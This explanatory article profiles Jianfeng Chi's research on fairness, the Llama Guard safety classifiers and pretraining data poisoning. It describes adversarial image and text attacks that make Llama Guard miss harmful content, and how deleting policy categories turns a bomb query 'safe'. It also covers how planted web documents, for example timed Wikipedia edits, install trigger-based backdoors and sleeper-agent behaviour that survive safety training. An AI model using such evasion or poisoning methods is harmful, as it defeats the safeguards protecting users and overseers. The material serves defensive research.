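# Jianfeng Chi on Llama Guard, Pretraining Poisoning and Fine-Tuning Safety

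## Jianfeng Chi's career and early work on fairness

Jianfeng Chi is a machine learning researcher who works on the safety of large language models, the systems behind chatbots and coding assistants. At Meta, which develops the Llama family of language models, Chi co-wrote the papers on Llama Guard, a series of classifiers that label messages to and from a chatbot as safe or unsafe. Chi also took part in studies of how planted documents in training data can corrupt a model, and of how a model keeps or loses its safety training when someone trains it further. Much of this work is relevant to models with publicly downloadable weights, the numbers a model learns in training. A company that publishes weights cannot recall them or monitor their use, so it matters which protections still work outside its control.

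Chi received a PhD in computer science from the University of Virginia in July 2022, with Yuan Tian as adviser. The first part of the thesis, *Towards Understanding and Practices of Ethical Artificial Intelligence*, develops language-processing tools that extract information from privacy policies, and the second part deals mostly with fairness. Chi then joined Meta, first in its GenAI group and later in Meta Superintelligence Labs, the division that now builds the company's models. *Large Reasoning Models Learn Better Alignment from Flawed Thinking* (Peng, Chen and colleagues, 2026), in a version dated August 31, 2026, lists Chi as last author under Meta Superintelligence Labs, with the note "Work done at Meta" and an openai.com address for correspondence. It doesn't give a job title at OpenAI or a date for any move.

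### Accuracy disparity

A model has an accuracy disparity when it errs more for one group of people than for another. Suppose a model predicts yearly medical costs for 900 people from a majority group and 100 from a minority. It is off by $2,000 for each person in the majority and by $5,000 for each person in the minority. With errors measured in thousands of dollars, the squared errors are 4 and 25, and the average over everyone is 0.9 × 4 + 0.1 × 25 = 6.1. A second model is off by $2,500 for everyone, so it has no disparity, but its average squared error is 6.25. Ordinary training minimises the overall average, so it favours the first model, even though that model's errors are two and a half times as large for the minority.

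In *Understanding and Mitigating Accuracy Disparity in Regression* (2021), first author Chi, with Tian, Geoffrey Gordon and Han Zhao, studied what causes accuracy gaps between groups and how training could reduce them. Regression means predicting a number, such as a cost, rather than choosing a category, as in classification. Earlier researchers had advised collecting more data, which is expensive or impossible in some fields, so the four looked for a remedy that works with existing data.

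They define the error of a model $h$ on group $a$ as the average squared difference between the true outcome $Y$ and the prediction $\hat{Y}$, and the error gap $\Delta_{\mathrm{Err}}(h)$ as the absolute difference between the two groups' errors. Their main theorem puts a ceiling on that gap:

$$\Delta_{\mathrm{Err}}(h) \le 8M^2\, d_{\mathrm{TV}}\big(\mathcal{D}_0(Y), \mathcal{D}_1(Y)\big) + 3M \min_{a \in \{0,1\}} \mathbb{E}_{\mathcal{D}_a}\Big[\big|\mathbb{E}_{\mathcal{D}_0^y}[\hat{Y}] - \mathbb{E}_{\mathcal{D}_1^y}[\hat{Y}]\big|\Big]$$

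Here $M$ is the largest absolute value that an outcome or a prediction can take. The first term measures how much the distributions of true outcomes differ between the two groups. It uses the total variation distance, $d_{\mathrm{TV}}$, which is the largest difference between the two groups' probabilities for any one event. Training can't change this term because it depends only on the data. The second term, which training can reduce, compares the average predictions for people from different groups who have the same true outcome. It is large if, for example, patients with real costs of $8,000 receive an average prediction of $8,000 in one group and $5,000 in the other.

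The upper bound is a very loose estimate of the actual gap. In the Adult dataset, which the paper uses in its experiments, 31 percent of one gender group and 11 percent of the other earn more than $50,000 a year. Income is coded as 0 or 1, so the bound's first term alone is about 8 × 0.2 = 1.6, although no squared error can exceed 1. An existing fairness method left gaps of only 0.06 to 0.07 on the same data. The theorem is useful because it separates the two sources of disparity and shows which one a training method can affect.

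A second theorem gives a floor under the sum of the two groups' errors. It depends on the Wasserstein distance $W_1$, the average distance by which one would have to shift one set of values to turn it into another:

$$\mathrm{Err}_{\mathcal{D}_0}(h) + \mathrm{Err}_{\mathcal{D}_1}(h) \ge \tfrac{1}{2}\Big[\big(W_1(\text{true outcomes}) - W_1(\text{predictions})\big)_+\Big]^2$$

Both distances are measured between the two groups, and the plus sign means that a negative difference counts as zero. Suppose everyone in one group has the outcome 0 and everyone in the other has the outcome 4. Statistical parity, the rule that both groups must receive the same distribution of predictions, makes the second distance zero, so the errors must add up to at least 8. Predicting 2 for everyone gives a total of exactly 8. It also makes the error gap zero, because the predictions are equally bad for both groups,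 so a small gap means little without a measure of overall accuracy.

### Two training methods and their results

The authors turned the second term of the ceiling into a training target. Their network has an encoder, which converts a person's data into a set of intermediate features, and a predictor, which converts the features into an answer. During training a third network, the adversary, receives the features together with the true outcome and guesses which group the person belongs to. Training adjusts the encoder so that its features help the predictor and mislead the adversary. In the first method, CENet, the objective is

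$$\min_{h,g}\max_{f}\ \mathrm{MSE}\big(h(g(X)), Y\big) - \lambda \cdot \mathrm{CE}\big(A \,\|\, f(g(X), Y)\big)$$

where $g$ is the encoder, $h$ the predictor and $f$ the adversary. MSE is the mean squared prediction error, CE is the adversary's error in guessing the group $A$, and $\lambda$ sets how much weight fairness gets against accuracy.

The adversary receives the true outcome because, when outcomes differ between groups, the outcome itself reveals something about group membership that the encoder cannot hide. The encoder only has to remove whatever else the features reveal about group membership. If adversarial training reaches equilibrium, the features carry no information about group among people with the same outcome, and the second term of the upper bound vanishes. The method needs group labels during training but not afterwards.

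WassersteinNet, the second method, replaces the adversary's prediction with an estimate of the Wasserstein distance between the two groups' features and outcomes. This distance is easier to optimise because it changes smoothly with the network's weights. The authors compared both methods with two earlier fairness techniques on five datasets, averaging over ten random seeds.

| Dataset | What the model predicts | Groups | Records | Result |
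|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adult | Income above or below $50,000 | Gender | 45,222 | Best trade-off; CENet unstable |
| COMPAS | Whether a defendant reoffends within two years | White, non-white | 6,172 | Best trade-off |
| Communities and Crime | Violent crime rate | Communities at least 80% white, others | 1,994 | Best trade-off; CENet unstable |
| Law School | Undergraduate grades | Gender | 1,823 | Smaller gap, large loss of accuracy |
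| Medical Insurance Cost | Medical expenses | Gender | 364 | Best trade-off; CENet unstable |

"Best trade-off" means that at a similar error gap, the new methods explained more of the variation in outcomes than the earlier ones did. WassersteinNet was more dependable than CENet. On three datasets, giving fairness more weight in CENet did not narrow the gap, which the authors attribute to the instability of adversarial training. They suspect that unequal noise in the two groups' data explains the poor result on Law School. The insurance result calls for some caution because the authors cut that simulated dataset to 33 men and 331 women, so a 30 percent test set holds only about ten men.

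In *Towards Return Parity in Markov Decision Processes*, Chi, Shen and colleagues (2021) studied fairness in systems that make a sequence of decisions, such as recommenders, and proposed that different groups should receive about the same total reward over the long run. Chi also co-wrote a 2020 paper, with Zhao as first author, on using adversarial training to hide sensitive information in data. In *Conditional Supervised Contrastive Learning for Fair Text Classification*, Chi, Chang and colleagues (2022) trained toxic-comment and occupation classifiers to have equal true positive and false positive rates across groups.

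The toxic-comment work is closest to what Chi did later at Meta. A false positive in that work is a harmless comment that the classifier marks as toxic, which the paper describes as unintentional censoring. A false negative is a toxic comment that the classifier misses. A classifier that screens a chatbot's messages makes the same two kinds of error, and tuning it to reduce one usually increases the other.

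### How developers train and protect a language model

A language model goes through more stages of training than those early classifiers. In pretraining, it learns to predict the next token (a word or part of a word) in a very large text collection. The pretrained model can continue a text fluently but makes a poor assistant until it goes through post-training. Developers may train it to imitate sample conversations, which is called supervised fine-tuning (SFT), or train it on pairs of answers with the better one marked, as in direct preference optimization (DPO). In reinforcement learning, the model produces its own answers, and training makes high-scoring answers more likely. Fine-tuning in the broad sense means any further training of an existing model on a smaller dataset, and both developers and customers do it.

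Model-level protection uses post-training to teach a model to refuse unsafe requests, such as a request for help making a weapon. With system-level protection, an application passes the user's message to a safeguard classifier, or guardrail, such as Llama Guard, and blocks the request if the classifier labels it unsafe. The application can check the model's reply in the same way before the user sees it. A developer can replace the classifier or change its rules without retraining the assistant.

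A company that runs a model on its own servers controls both the model's refusals and any classifier that runs beside it. With an open-weight model, whose trained parameters anyone can download, run and alter, whoever downloads the model decides whether to run a classifier. The refusals come with the weights, but further training can weaken them.

### Meta's releases, open and closed

For several years Meta was the best-known American company to publish its models' weights. It released the first open-weight Llama models in February 2023 (Fortune, 2026) and later released the Llama Guard classifiers in the same way. In July 2025 chief executive Mark Zuckerberg wrote that Meta would have to be "careful about what we choose to open-source" (Fortune, 2025), and in April 2026 the company launched its new flagship model, Muse Spark, as a proprietary product. Many developers had built on Llama,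 and *Life After Llama*, an article published by the education company DeepLearning.AI, describes the change as a significant loss for them.

Meta returned to open models on August 10, 2026, when it released Muse Glimmer, a model with 30 billion parameters that runs on a personal computer. According to SiliconANGLE's *Meta releases open-source Muse Glimmer model with 30B parameters* (2026), it was Meta's first open model in more than a year, and Meta had trained it on data generated by the proprietary Muse Spark series. Meta also planned to publish the weights of a version of Muse Spark within weeks, according to eWeek's *Meta Reopens AI Models as Zuckerberg Warns Against 'Closed' AI*. In an essay published the same day, *The Future is for Everyone*, Zuckerberg argued that safety rests on a balance of power and that concentrating advanced AI in a few institutions is itself a danger.

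The larger model followed on October 15. Meta's *Introducing Muse Spark Open, The Most Capable US Open‑Weight Model to Date* (2026) says it has 816 billion parameters, with 42 billion active at a time. It can run on two high-end desktop computers together. The licence sets limited commercial terms, and many developers pay nothing. Meta gave the model additional safety post-training because of the particular risks of open weights, and reported that it met the thresholds in the company's own risk framework, but had yet to publish a full evaluation report. On the same day, PyTorch's *Muse Spark 1.2 Is Now Open Weights* (2026) announced tools for supervised fine-tuning and reinforcement learning, so anyone with enough computing power can retrain the weights that hold the extra safety training.

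## How Llama Guard classifies text and images

Retraining an assistant to stop refusing does not alter the safeguard classifier that runs beside it. Meta released the first Llama Guard in December 2023 for developers who wanted such a check around their own chatbots. Inan, Upasani and colleagues (2023) explained in *Llama Guard* that existing moderation services, such as OpenAI's, did not fit because they enforced a fixed policy and ran only on their owners' servers, so customers could not adapt them. The services also did not distinguish a user's message from a chatbot's reply, although users mostly ask for information and chatbots mostly provide it. Chi was the third of the paper's eleven authors.

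### Request and verdict

The team built Llama Guard by fine-tuning Llama 2 7B, a language model with seven billion parameters, to read a request and reply with a verdict. The request starts with the task, which is to judge either the user's messages (prompt classification) or the assistant's (response classification). The guidelines follow, as a numbered list of unsafe categories with a description of each. The conversation comes after the guidelines, and the request ends with instructions on the format of the answer.

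Llama Guard answers "safe" or "unsafe". If the answer is "unsafe", a second line gives the codes of the violated categories. In the paper's example, a user asks how to buy a tiger in America and the assistant suggests stealing one from a zoo. The question is safe, but the reply is unsafe under category O3, criminal planning.

Because the verdict is a single token, the probability the model assigns to "unsafe" can be used as a score. A deployer might flag everything that scores above 0.5, or set a lower threshold to catch more harmful content but with more false alarms.

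Llama Guard's dataset had 13,997 examples, which is small by the standards of language models, and a quarter of them went into the test set. The team took opening messages from a public Anthropic dataset and had an internal Llama model write replies, some cooperative and some refusing. Meta's red team, which usually probes systems for weaknesses, then labelled each message and reply under six categories.

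On the test's prompts, with the threshold at 0.5, Llama Guard had a precision of 0.880, meaning that 88.0% of the prompts it flagged were unsafe, and a recall of 0.864, meaning that it caught 86.4% of the unsafe prompts. OpenAI's moderation service had almost the same precision but a recall of only 0.250. The comparison favours Llama Guard, because the labels follow Meta's categories and OpenAI's service has no category for weapons or drugs.

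### Changing the policy

Each request includes the guidelines, so a deployer can edit them without retraining the model. This works only if the classifier bases its verdict on the categories listed in the request. To train it to do so, Inan and colleagues altered their training examples. In some, they deleted a random selection of the categories that the conversation did not violate and kept the verdict. In others, they deleted every category that the conversation did violate and changed the verdict to "safe". A plan for arson could therefore be unsafe under one list and safe under another, and the model had to use the list to get both right. The team also shuffled the category numbers so that the model could not memorise what a code such as O3 stood for.

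Hugging Face (2025), a company that hosts models for download, demonstrated the effect with Llama Guard 4, the latest version. The classifier labeled a question about how to make a bomb "unsafe" and returned the code for indiscriminate weapons. After Hugging Face removed that category and two crime categories from the list, the classifier labeled the same question "safe." Developers can also rewrite the category descriptions, according to Meta's *Model Cards & Prompt formats*.

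The 2023 paper tested how well the first version adapts to a different policy, using a test set that OpenAI had labelled under its own policy. It measured the area under the precision-recall curve, which summarises performance over all thresholds and has a maximum of 1. Llama Guard scored 0.837 with Meta's categories, 0.847 with OpenAI's categories, and 0.872 when the request also contained two to four examples per category. OpenAI's own service scored 0.856. Most of Llama Guard's gain came from the examples. Switching to OpenAI's categories alone added only 0.01, perhaps because the two policies overlap.

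Further training adapts the classifier more effectively. On ToxicChat, a set of real messages from users to chatbots, Llama Guard needed 20 percent of the training data to match a plain Llama 2 7B trained on all of it. A classifier can still do badly on material far from its original categories. In *Poly-Guard* (2025), which includes a test set based on the EU AI Act, the first Llama Guard had an average F1 score of 0.130 and Llama Guard 2 had 0.478. F1 is the harmonic mean of precision and recall, $2PR/(P+R)$, so it is low whenever either is low.

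### Llama Guard 3 Vision

The early versions read only text. *Llama Guard 3 Vision* (Chi, Karn and colleagues, 2024) extended the method to conversations about an image. Chi is the first of the paper's four core contributors and the contact for correspondence. The team fine-tuned an 11-billion-parameter version of Llama 3.2 that accepts images, and used 13 hazard categories from MLCommons, an industry group that publishes AI benchmarks. One rule is specific to images. If a user asks who a real person in a photograph is, any reply that tries to identify the person counts as a privacy violation, even if the name is wrong.

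People wrote the prompts and paired them with images. Meta's Llama models wrote both harmless and harmful replies, and either people or the largest Llama 3.1 model labelled the results. The final training set had 22,500 examples for prompt classification and 40,034 for response classification. The paper compares the classifier with OpenAI's GPT-4o on an internal test set. The false positive rate in the table is the share of safe items that a classifier flags.

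| Task | Classifier | Precision | Recall | F1 | False positive rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prompts | Llama Guard 3 Vision | 0.891 | 0.623 | 0.733 | 0.052 |
| Prompts | GPT-4o | 0.544 | 0.843 | 0.661 | 0.485 |
| Responses | Llama Guard 3 Vision | 0.961 | 0.916 | 0.938 | 0.016 |
| Responses | GPT-4o | 0.579 | 0.788 | 0.667 | 0.243 |

GPT-4o sometimes refused to classify an item, and the authors counted each refusal as "unsafe". This raised GPT-4o's recall when the item was harmful and its false positive rate when the item was safe. The paper gives no count of the refusals, so readers can't work out how GPT-4o would have done without them. GPT-4o also had to apply the categories from a description alone, while Llama Guard 3 Vision had trained on tens of thousands of examples.

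Llama Guard 3 Vision misses more than a third of harmful prompts but only about a twelfth of harmful responses. The authors attribute the difference to ambiguous prompts. If a user sends a photograph of several objects and asks "how do I buy this", whether the request is harmful depends on which object the user means. The assistant's reply usually makes this clear, so they recommend classifying the response in such cases.

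Results also vary by category. On responses, F1 was 0.995 for indiscriminate weapons and 0.698 for child exploitation, the lowest of the thirteen categories. Defamation and elections both scored above 0.95. The authors still advise using more complex systems where those two categories matter a lot, because a correct verdict can depend on current facts that the classifier lacks.

### False alarms when harm is rare

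The precision of 0.961 depends on how much harmful material the test set contains. Let $p$ be the share of items that are harmful, $r$ the recall and $f$ the false positive rate. Then

$$\text{precision} = \frac{r\,p}{r\,p + f\,(1-p)}$$

The published figures fit this formula when $p$ is about 0.3, so roughly three in ten test responses were harmful. Most chatbots produce harmful responses far less often. Suppose 1 percent of 10,000 conversations contain a harmful response. The classifier catches about 92 of the 100 harmful ones (0.916 × 100). It also flags about 158 of the 9,900 safe ones (0.016 × 9,900). Of the 250 flags, 92 are correct, a precision of about 37 percent.

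Prompt classification would do worse at the same rate of harm. It would catch 62 harmful prompts and flag about 515 safe ones, so only one flag in nine would be right. Whether that many false flags is tolerable depends on what happens to a flagged message. Sending 250 conversations to a second, slower check adds little work, but a product that blocks every flagged message would turn away more innocent users than harmful ones.

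### Attacks on the classifier

These figures come from ordinary conversations. Chi and colleagues also tested how the classifier performs when someone deliberately alters an image or text to get a verdict of "safe". They gave the simulated attacker full access to the classifier's weights, which is realistic because Meta publishes them. The image attack used 100 harmful conversations and the text attack another 100. Both sets differ from the main test set, so the miss rates without an attack also differ.

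| What the classifier judges | What the attacker changes | Missed without attack | Missed under attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt | Image, slightly | 21% | 70% |
| Prompt | Image, without limit | 21% | 82% |
| Response | Image, slightly | 6% | 22% |
| Response | Image, without limit | 6% | 27% |
| Prompt | Text of the prompt | 4% | 72% |
| Response | Text of the prompt | 16% | 30% |
| Response | Text of the response | 16% | 75% |

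A slight change here means no pixel value moves by more than 8 on a 0-to-255 scale. Prompt classification fails most of the time under either attack. Response classification fails much less often when the attacker controls only the prompt. The authors infer that the classifier relies mainly on the reply rather than the manipulated prompt. Response classification does fail when the attacker can place text in the reply, but this is harder in practice because the attacker must first get past the assistant's safety training and then make the assistant reproduce the text.

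The researchers consider these results a reasonable upper bound on the danger in practice, because their tests let the attacker tailor each attack to a harmful reply that a real attacker would probably never see. The bound holds only for the two attacks they tried, and a stronger one could do more damage. The samples are also small. With 100 conversations, a 30 percent miss rate has a margin of error of about nine percentage points.

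They mainly advise checking both prompts and responses. They also suggest adversarial training, in which the classifier learns from manipulated examples. Safety-critical applications could limit the use of images or add a text-only classifier. Against text attacks, they recommend a perplexity filter, which rejects text that a language model finds very improbable, though they expect more sophisticated attackers to get around it. They describe the classifier's main purpose as making typical, benign use safer, with protection against determined attackers as an extra layer.

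### A version for phones

An 11-billion-parameter classifier is too large for an ordinary phone. Fedorov, Plawiak and colleagues (2024), in *Llama Guard 3-1B-INT4*, shrank a text-only version until it fitted. Chi is one of the paper's 20 authors. They started from the smallest Llama 3.2 model, which takes up 2.8 GB on a phone, and reduced it in several steps:

- **Pruning.** The team measured how much each part of the network contributed, then cut the number of layers from 16 to 12 and narrowed the ones that remained. This brought the size to 2.1 GB.
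- **Quantization.** A model normally stores each weight in 16 bits. The team stored most weights in 4 bits, which allow only 16 different values, and trained the model with this rounding in place so that it could adjust. The size fell to 0.9 GB. Rounding the table that converts input tokens into numbers brought it to 0.5 GB.
- **A smaller output vocabulary.** A Llama model can produce about 128,000 different tokens, but the classifier needs only 20: the two verdicts, the category numbers and a few formatting marks. Removing the rest of the output layer saved 131 MB and left a model of 0.44 GB.

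To recover lost accuracy, the team used distillation, in which a small model learns to imitate the output probabilities of a larger one. The larger model was an 8-billion-parameter Llama Guard, identified as version 2 in one place in the paper and version 3 in another. Distillation raised F1 by 1.3 percentage points over ordinary fine-tuning. On a Motorola Razr phone, the finished classifier produced its first token, which is its verdict, within 2.5 seconds.

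According to the paper's introduction, the compressed model has a better F1 score and false positive rate than the uncompressed 1B model in English and in five of eight other languages. The paper's results support this only for English.

| Language | F1, uncompressed | F1, compressed | False positives, uncompressed | False positives, compressed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | 0.899 | 0.904 | 9.0% | 8.4% |
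| French | 0.939 | 0.873 | 1.2% | 7.2% |
| German | 0.851 | 0.847 | 6.0% | 13.5% |
| Italian | 0.897 | 0.897 | 11.1% | 11.1% |
| Spanish | 0.840 | 0.855 | 8.4% | 8.4% |
| Portuguese | 0.798 | 0.844 | 10.8% | 11.2% |
| Hindi | 0.815 | 0.782 | 8.8% | 10.4% |
| Vietnamese | 0.819 | 0.825 | 9.9% | 13.0% |
| Indonesian | 0.875 | 0.833 | 8.3% | 12.1% |

The compressed model's F1 is equal or higher in four of the eight languages (Italian, Spanish, Portuguese and Vietnamese). A later passage makes the narrower claim that F1 scores are "on par or higher" in five, which is true if German counts as on par, since the compressed model's score there is only 0.004 lower. The false positive rate did not improve in any language, and it rose by six percentage points or more in German and French. The compressed model is also much weaker in Hindi (F1 of 0.782) than in English (0.904), an accuracy disparity of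 the kind Chi studied before joining Meta.

### Llama Guard 4 and independent tests

Meta released Llama Guard 4 on April 29, 2025. It has 12 billion parameters, accepts several images at once, and adds a fourteenth category for attempts to abuse tools that run code. Meta made it from Llama 4 Scout, a larger model whose layers each contain one shared block and sixteen specialised ones. Meta deleted the specialised blocks and fine-tuned what was left. Hugging Face's *Llama Guard 4 12B*, a copy of Meta's model card, lists no individual contributors.

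Meta's figures for the new classifier are much lower than those in the earlier papers. On responses, recall was 69 percent for English text, 43 percent for other languages and 41 percent for conversations with one image. The single-image figure was ten points higher than Llama Guard 3 Vision's, which implies that the older model's recall was about 31 percent on this test, compared with 92 percent in its own paper. The new test gives every category equal weight, so rare and difficult categories count for more, and the material may also be harder. Recall figures for these classifiers are therefore hard to interpret without knowing how they were tested.

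Two independent studies tested the classifiers on text. *Evaluating the Robustness of Large Language Model Safety Guardrails Against Adversarial Attacks* (Young, 2025) tested ten public guardrail models on 1,445 prompts. Llama Guard 3-8B let through 97.3 percent of the harmless prompts but detected only 21.8 percent of the 935 that Young wanted flagged. The smaller Llama Guard 3-1B, in its uncompressed form, detected 57.6 percent but let through only 64.1 percent of the harmless ones. Of the 935 prompts, 700 came from collections of jailbreaks, which are prompts written to get around a model's safety training. Llama Guard looks for harmful subject matter, and Meta offers a separate classifier, Prompt Guard, for jailbreaks, so part of the low score comes from testing Llama Guard on a different task.

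Young also wrote 145 new prompts, many of which present a harmful request as business or research. Llama Guard 3-8B classified 24.8 percent of these correctly, and the 1B model 51.0 percent. The accuracy of the best model overall, Alibaba's Qwen3Guard-8B, fell from 91.0 percent on public prompts to 33.8 percent on the new ones. Young suspects that guardrail developers have fitted their models to public benchmarks, possibly by training on them, but notes that the study cannot prove it.

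*BELLS-O* (Waibl, Michalak and Mariaccia, 2026) used only clear-cut cases. Llama Guard 4 detected 70.4 percent of harmful prompts, with a false positive rate of 2.0 percent, and 82.3 percent of harmful responses, with a false positive rate of 2.7 percent. As in Chi's image tests, responses were easier to classify than prompts. The best specialised guardrail was again Qwen3Guard-8B, which detected 94.9 percent of harmful prompts and 95.8 percent of harmful responses with no false positives. A general-purpose open-weight model, gpt-oss-120b, detected 93.5 percent of harmful prompts when given a short instruction to label them.

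Some of Llama Guard 4's misses probably come from its policy. The benchmark counts stealing a colleague's ideas and manipulating a partner as harmful, but neither clearly fits any of Meta's fourteen categories. A deployer could add a category for such cases, but Waibl and colleagues tested each guardrail in its standard format. They also tested Prompt Guard, which detected fewer than 7 percent of two types of jailbreak, so adding it to Llama Guard would still leave some attacks undetected.

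### What public weights mean for a classifier

Anyone can download Llama Guard and run it. An attacker can try thousands of altered prompts on a private copy before sending one to a real product, and the product's owner sees none of the failed attempts. A company that keeps its classifier on its own servers can at least limit and record the attempts. Being able to download Llama Guard also lets researchers such as Young test it, and lets a hospital or school fine-tune it for its own rules without sending conversations to an outside service.

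Anyone running an open-weight assistant can leave Llama Guard out or delete categories from its list. Neither step requires any training or more technical skill than running the assistant.

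## How poisoned pretraining data survives later training

What a model learns in pretraining is much harder to change than a safeguard classifier, which a deployer can replace in minutes. Most pretraining text comes from the public web, where anyone can publish. In data poisoning, an attacker plants documents there, hoping that a future model will learn a chosen behaviour from them. Earlier experiments on large language models poisoned the smaller post-training datasets, which developers often check by hand. *Persistent Pre-Training Poisoning of LLMs* (Zhang, Rando et al., 2024) instead poisoned the pretraining data and measured which effects remained once the models had become chatbots. Yiming Zhang and Javier Rando led the study jointly, and Chi is fourth of its eight authors.

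The study's attacker can add documents with any content, up to a fixed share of the pretraining data. The attacker does not know the model's architecture, cannot choose when the documents appear in training, and has no influence over post-training. To match these limits, the researchers scattered the poisoned documents at random through the data. They wrote the documents as conversations in the formats of five existing chatbots, none of which matched the format they later used in post-training.

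In *OLMo*, Groeneveld, Beltagy and colleagues (2024) released a family of language models with their training data and code. Zhang and colleagues used that code to pretrain models of five sizes, from 604 million to 7 billion parameters, on 100 billion tokens each. They then applied SFT and DPO, using one public dataset for helpfulness and another for safety. In most experiments, the attacker controlled 0.1 percent of the pretraining data, or 100 million tokens. The smallest share that still had a clear effect after post-training was 0.001 percent, or one million tokens.

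### Four attacks and their results

The team trained separate models for four attacks. Three of the attacks plant a backdoor, a behaviour that appears only when the user's message contains a chosen string of characters called the trigger. The fourth changes the model's answers for everyone.

| Attacker's aim | Trigger | Measure | Result after SFT and DPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Make the model produce gibberish | Yes | Share of replies that a second model finds extremely improbable | Up to 100% with the trigger |
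| Make it repeat a private prompt | Yes | Share of the prompt that appears in the reply | Beats a hand-written attack on clean models, except at 604M |
| Make it favour a product or a false fact | No | How often it rates the attacker's answer as more probable | Consistent bias towards the attacker's answer |
| Make it comply with harmful requests | Yes | Share of unsafe replies | No consistent increase |

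The gibberish attack was the most effective. Without the trigger, the poisoned models' output was as normal as that of clean models, so a developer running standard tests would be unlikely to notice the backdoor. Testing each amount of poisoned data required pretraining more models, so the researchers used only this attack to look for the minimum effective amount below 0.1 percent. Poisoning 0.01 percent of the data worked about as well as 0.1 percent, and 0.001 percent was still clearly effective.

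The second attack could expose the instructions a company has written for its chatbot, or private information in them. Its advantage over the hand-written attack grew when the attacker could try several times and keep the best result.

For the third attack, the researchers chose 50 pairs of competing products and 50 factual comparisons, such as which of two mountains is taller. In the factual comparisons, the poison always supported the wrong answer. They tested each pair with questions that had not appeared in the poison and compared the probabilities the model assigned to two prepared answers. This shows a bias in the model's preferences, but the effect might be weaker in the ordinary replies a user reads.

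The authors call an attack persistent if it has any measurable effect after post-training compared with a clean model. By this standard, three of the four attacks persisted, but only the gibberish attack worked almost every time.

Larger models were more vulnerable to prompt extraction, but the other attacks showed no clear pattern with size. Later findings on model size conflict. In *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda*, Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues (2026) repeated the product-preference attack with three pairs of companies. In their 65-million-parameter model, poisoning 0.1 percent of the data raised the preference for the attacker's company by 18.6 percentage points after pretraining, and 7.4 points remained after SFT. In their 1.3-billion-parameter model, SFT reduced the effect from 19.0 points to 2.6. In *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*,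 Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026) found that the effects of pretraining poison could survive clean post-training in agents (models that carry out tasks on a computer) and were stronger in larger models.

### The jailbreak backdoor and "sleeper agents"

The fourth attack failed, whereas backdoors outlasted safety training in the "sleeper agents" study that Evan Hubinger and colleagues published earlier in 2024. The two teams planted their backdoors at different stages. According to Zhang and colleagues, Hubinger's team fine-tuned models that had already been pretrained on a large amount of malicious data, then gave them safety training. The study showed that safety training may not remove a backdoor once a model has learned it well, but it didn't test whether an attacker who can only publish web pages could teach a model such a backdoor.

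In Zhang's experiment, the poison was spread thinly through ordinary text, and the models did learn something from it. When the trigger was present, the poisoned models often produced incoherent text, which Llama Guard 2, the study's safety judge, did not classify as unsafe. Zhang and coauthors suggest that the models were too weak to learn the full pattern, which was to answer harmful questions coherently. Each model had only about 5 percent of OLMo's full training. The 7B model averaged 51 percent on eight standard benchmarks, against 63 percent for the fully trained OLMo of the same size. Safety training might therefore fail to erase the same backdoor in a more capable model.

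Whether a backdoor survives also depends on the type of later training. *Sequential Data Poisoning in LLM Post-Training* (2026) reports that DPO on clean data deactivated a backdoor that the researchers had planted during SFT. The review *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) describes a specialised form of adversarial training that made backdoor removal more effective, even when the defender did not know the trigger.

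### Could an attacker poison enough of the web?

Zhang and colleagues argue that an attacker could poison 0.1 percent of the training data through Wikipedia alone. Training datasets use periodic snapshots of Wikipedia rather than the live site. The snapshot process copies articles in a predictable order, so a malicious edit made at the right moment can enter the permanent copy even if volunteers soon revert it. *Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical* (Carlini, Jagielski and colleagues, 2023) estimated that 6.5 percent of such edits to English Wikipedia would get through. Zhang and colleagues put Wikipedia's share of OLMo's training data at 4.3 percent and multiplied the two figures to get about 0.27 percent.

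The 4.3 percent appears to be a misread unit. Soldaini, Kinney and colleagues (2024), in *Dolma*, the paper that describes OLMo's dataset, list 4.3 *billion* tokens from Wikipedia and its sister project Wikibooks, out of 3,059 billion. That is 0.14 percent, and the product is then

$$0.065 \times 0.0014 \approx 0.00009 = 0.009\%$$

This is less than a tenth of the 0.1 percent poisoning rate the study tested for the prompt-extraction and belief attacks, so Wikipedia alone could not supply enough poisoned data to reach that rate. It is still about nine times the rate that was enough to make models produce gibberish.

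Even 0.009 percent may be too high, because the 6.5 percent is a share of articles, and the attacker would have to replace the whole text of each one. Carlini and colleagues also expected limits on editing and bans on suspicious accounts to lower the figure. But developers often give Wikipedia extra weight in training, which would raise the poison's share.

### Why the number of documents matters more than the percentage

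A year later, Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025), in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, found that an attack's success depends on the number of poisoned documents rather than their percentage of the training data. They planted a backdoor that makes models output gibberish in models of 600 million to 13 billion parameters, increasing the training data in proportion to model size. In every model, 250 poisoned documents were enough, but 100 were not.

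Those 250 documents contain about 420,000 tokens. They made up 0.0035 percent of the smallest model's training data and 0.00016 percent of the largest model's. The effect was about the same despite this 22-fold difference in share. If the attacker had needed to poison 0.1 percent of the training data, the largest model would have required 260 million poisoned tokens, roughly 600 times as many. The authors attribute the similar effect to larger models learning from fewer examples, which offsets the dilution by clean text.

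Zhang's experiment could not have shown whether the number of poisoned tokens or their share of the data matters, because every model trained on 100 billion tokens, so 0.001 percent always meant one million tokens. The two studies are otherwise consistent, since 420,000 tokens falls between the lowest amount Zhang and colleagues tried, 100,000 tokens, and the lowest that clearly worked.

The Wikipedia estimate also changes when the number of poisoned documents needed is fixed. If 6.5 percent of edits get through, an attacker would need about 3,850 attempts to place 250 documents, however large the rest of the dataset is. Collecting more web text therefore doesn't protect a developer, and it gives attackers more places to publish.

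Souly and colleagues tested two simple behaviours in pretraining, gibberish and a switch from English to German, and more complex ones may need more poisoned examples. They did not test whether the pretraining backdoors survive realistic post-training. The rule also has exceptions, such as the fine-tuning attack in *Phantom Transfer* (Draganov, Dur and colleagues, 2026), where success depended on the share of poisoned examples.

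### Can developers filter out the poison?

Zhang and colleagues did not test any filters, but they doubted that the quality filters developers already apply to web text would stop a determined attacker. A toxicity filter might catch some of the jailbreak documents, and a filter for improbable text might catch gibberish, but the prompt-repeating and belief documents are ordinary English with none of the usual signs of low quality. Filters also have gaps. For example, OLMo's developers did not apply their toxicity filter to Wikipedia.

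Stricter filtering also leaves less data for training. When Soldaini and colleagues built Dolma, a strict toxicity threshold would have removed 29 to 35 percent of the web text they tested, compared with 5.5 to 7.3 percent for a lenient one. Models trained on the strictly filtered text generally performed better, but the team chose the lenient threshold to keep enough data.

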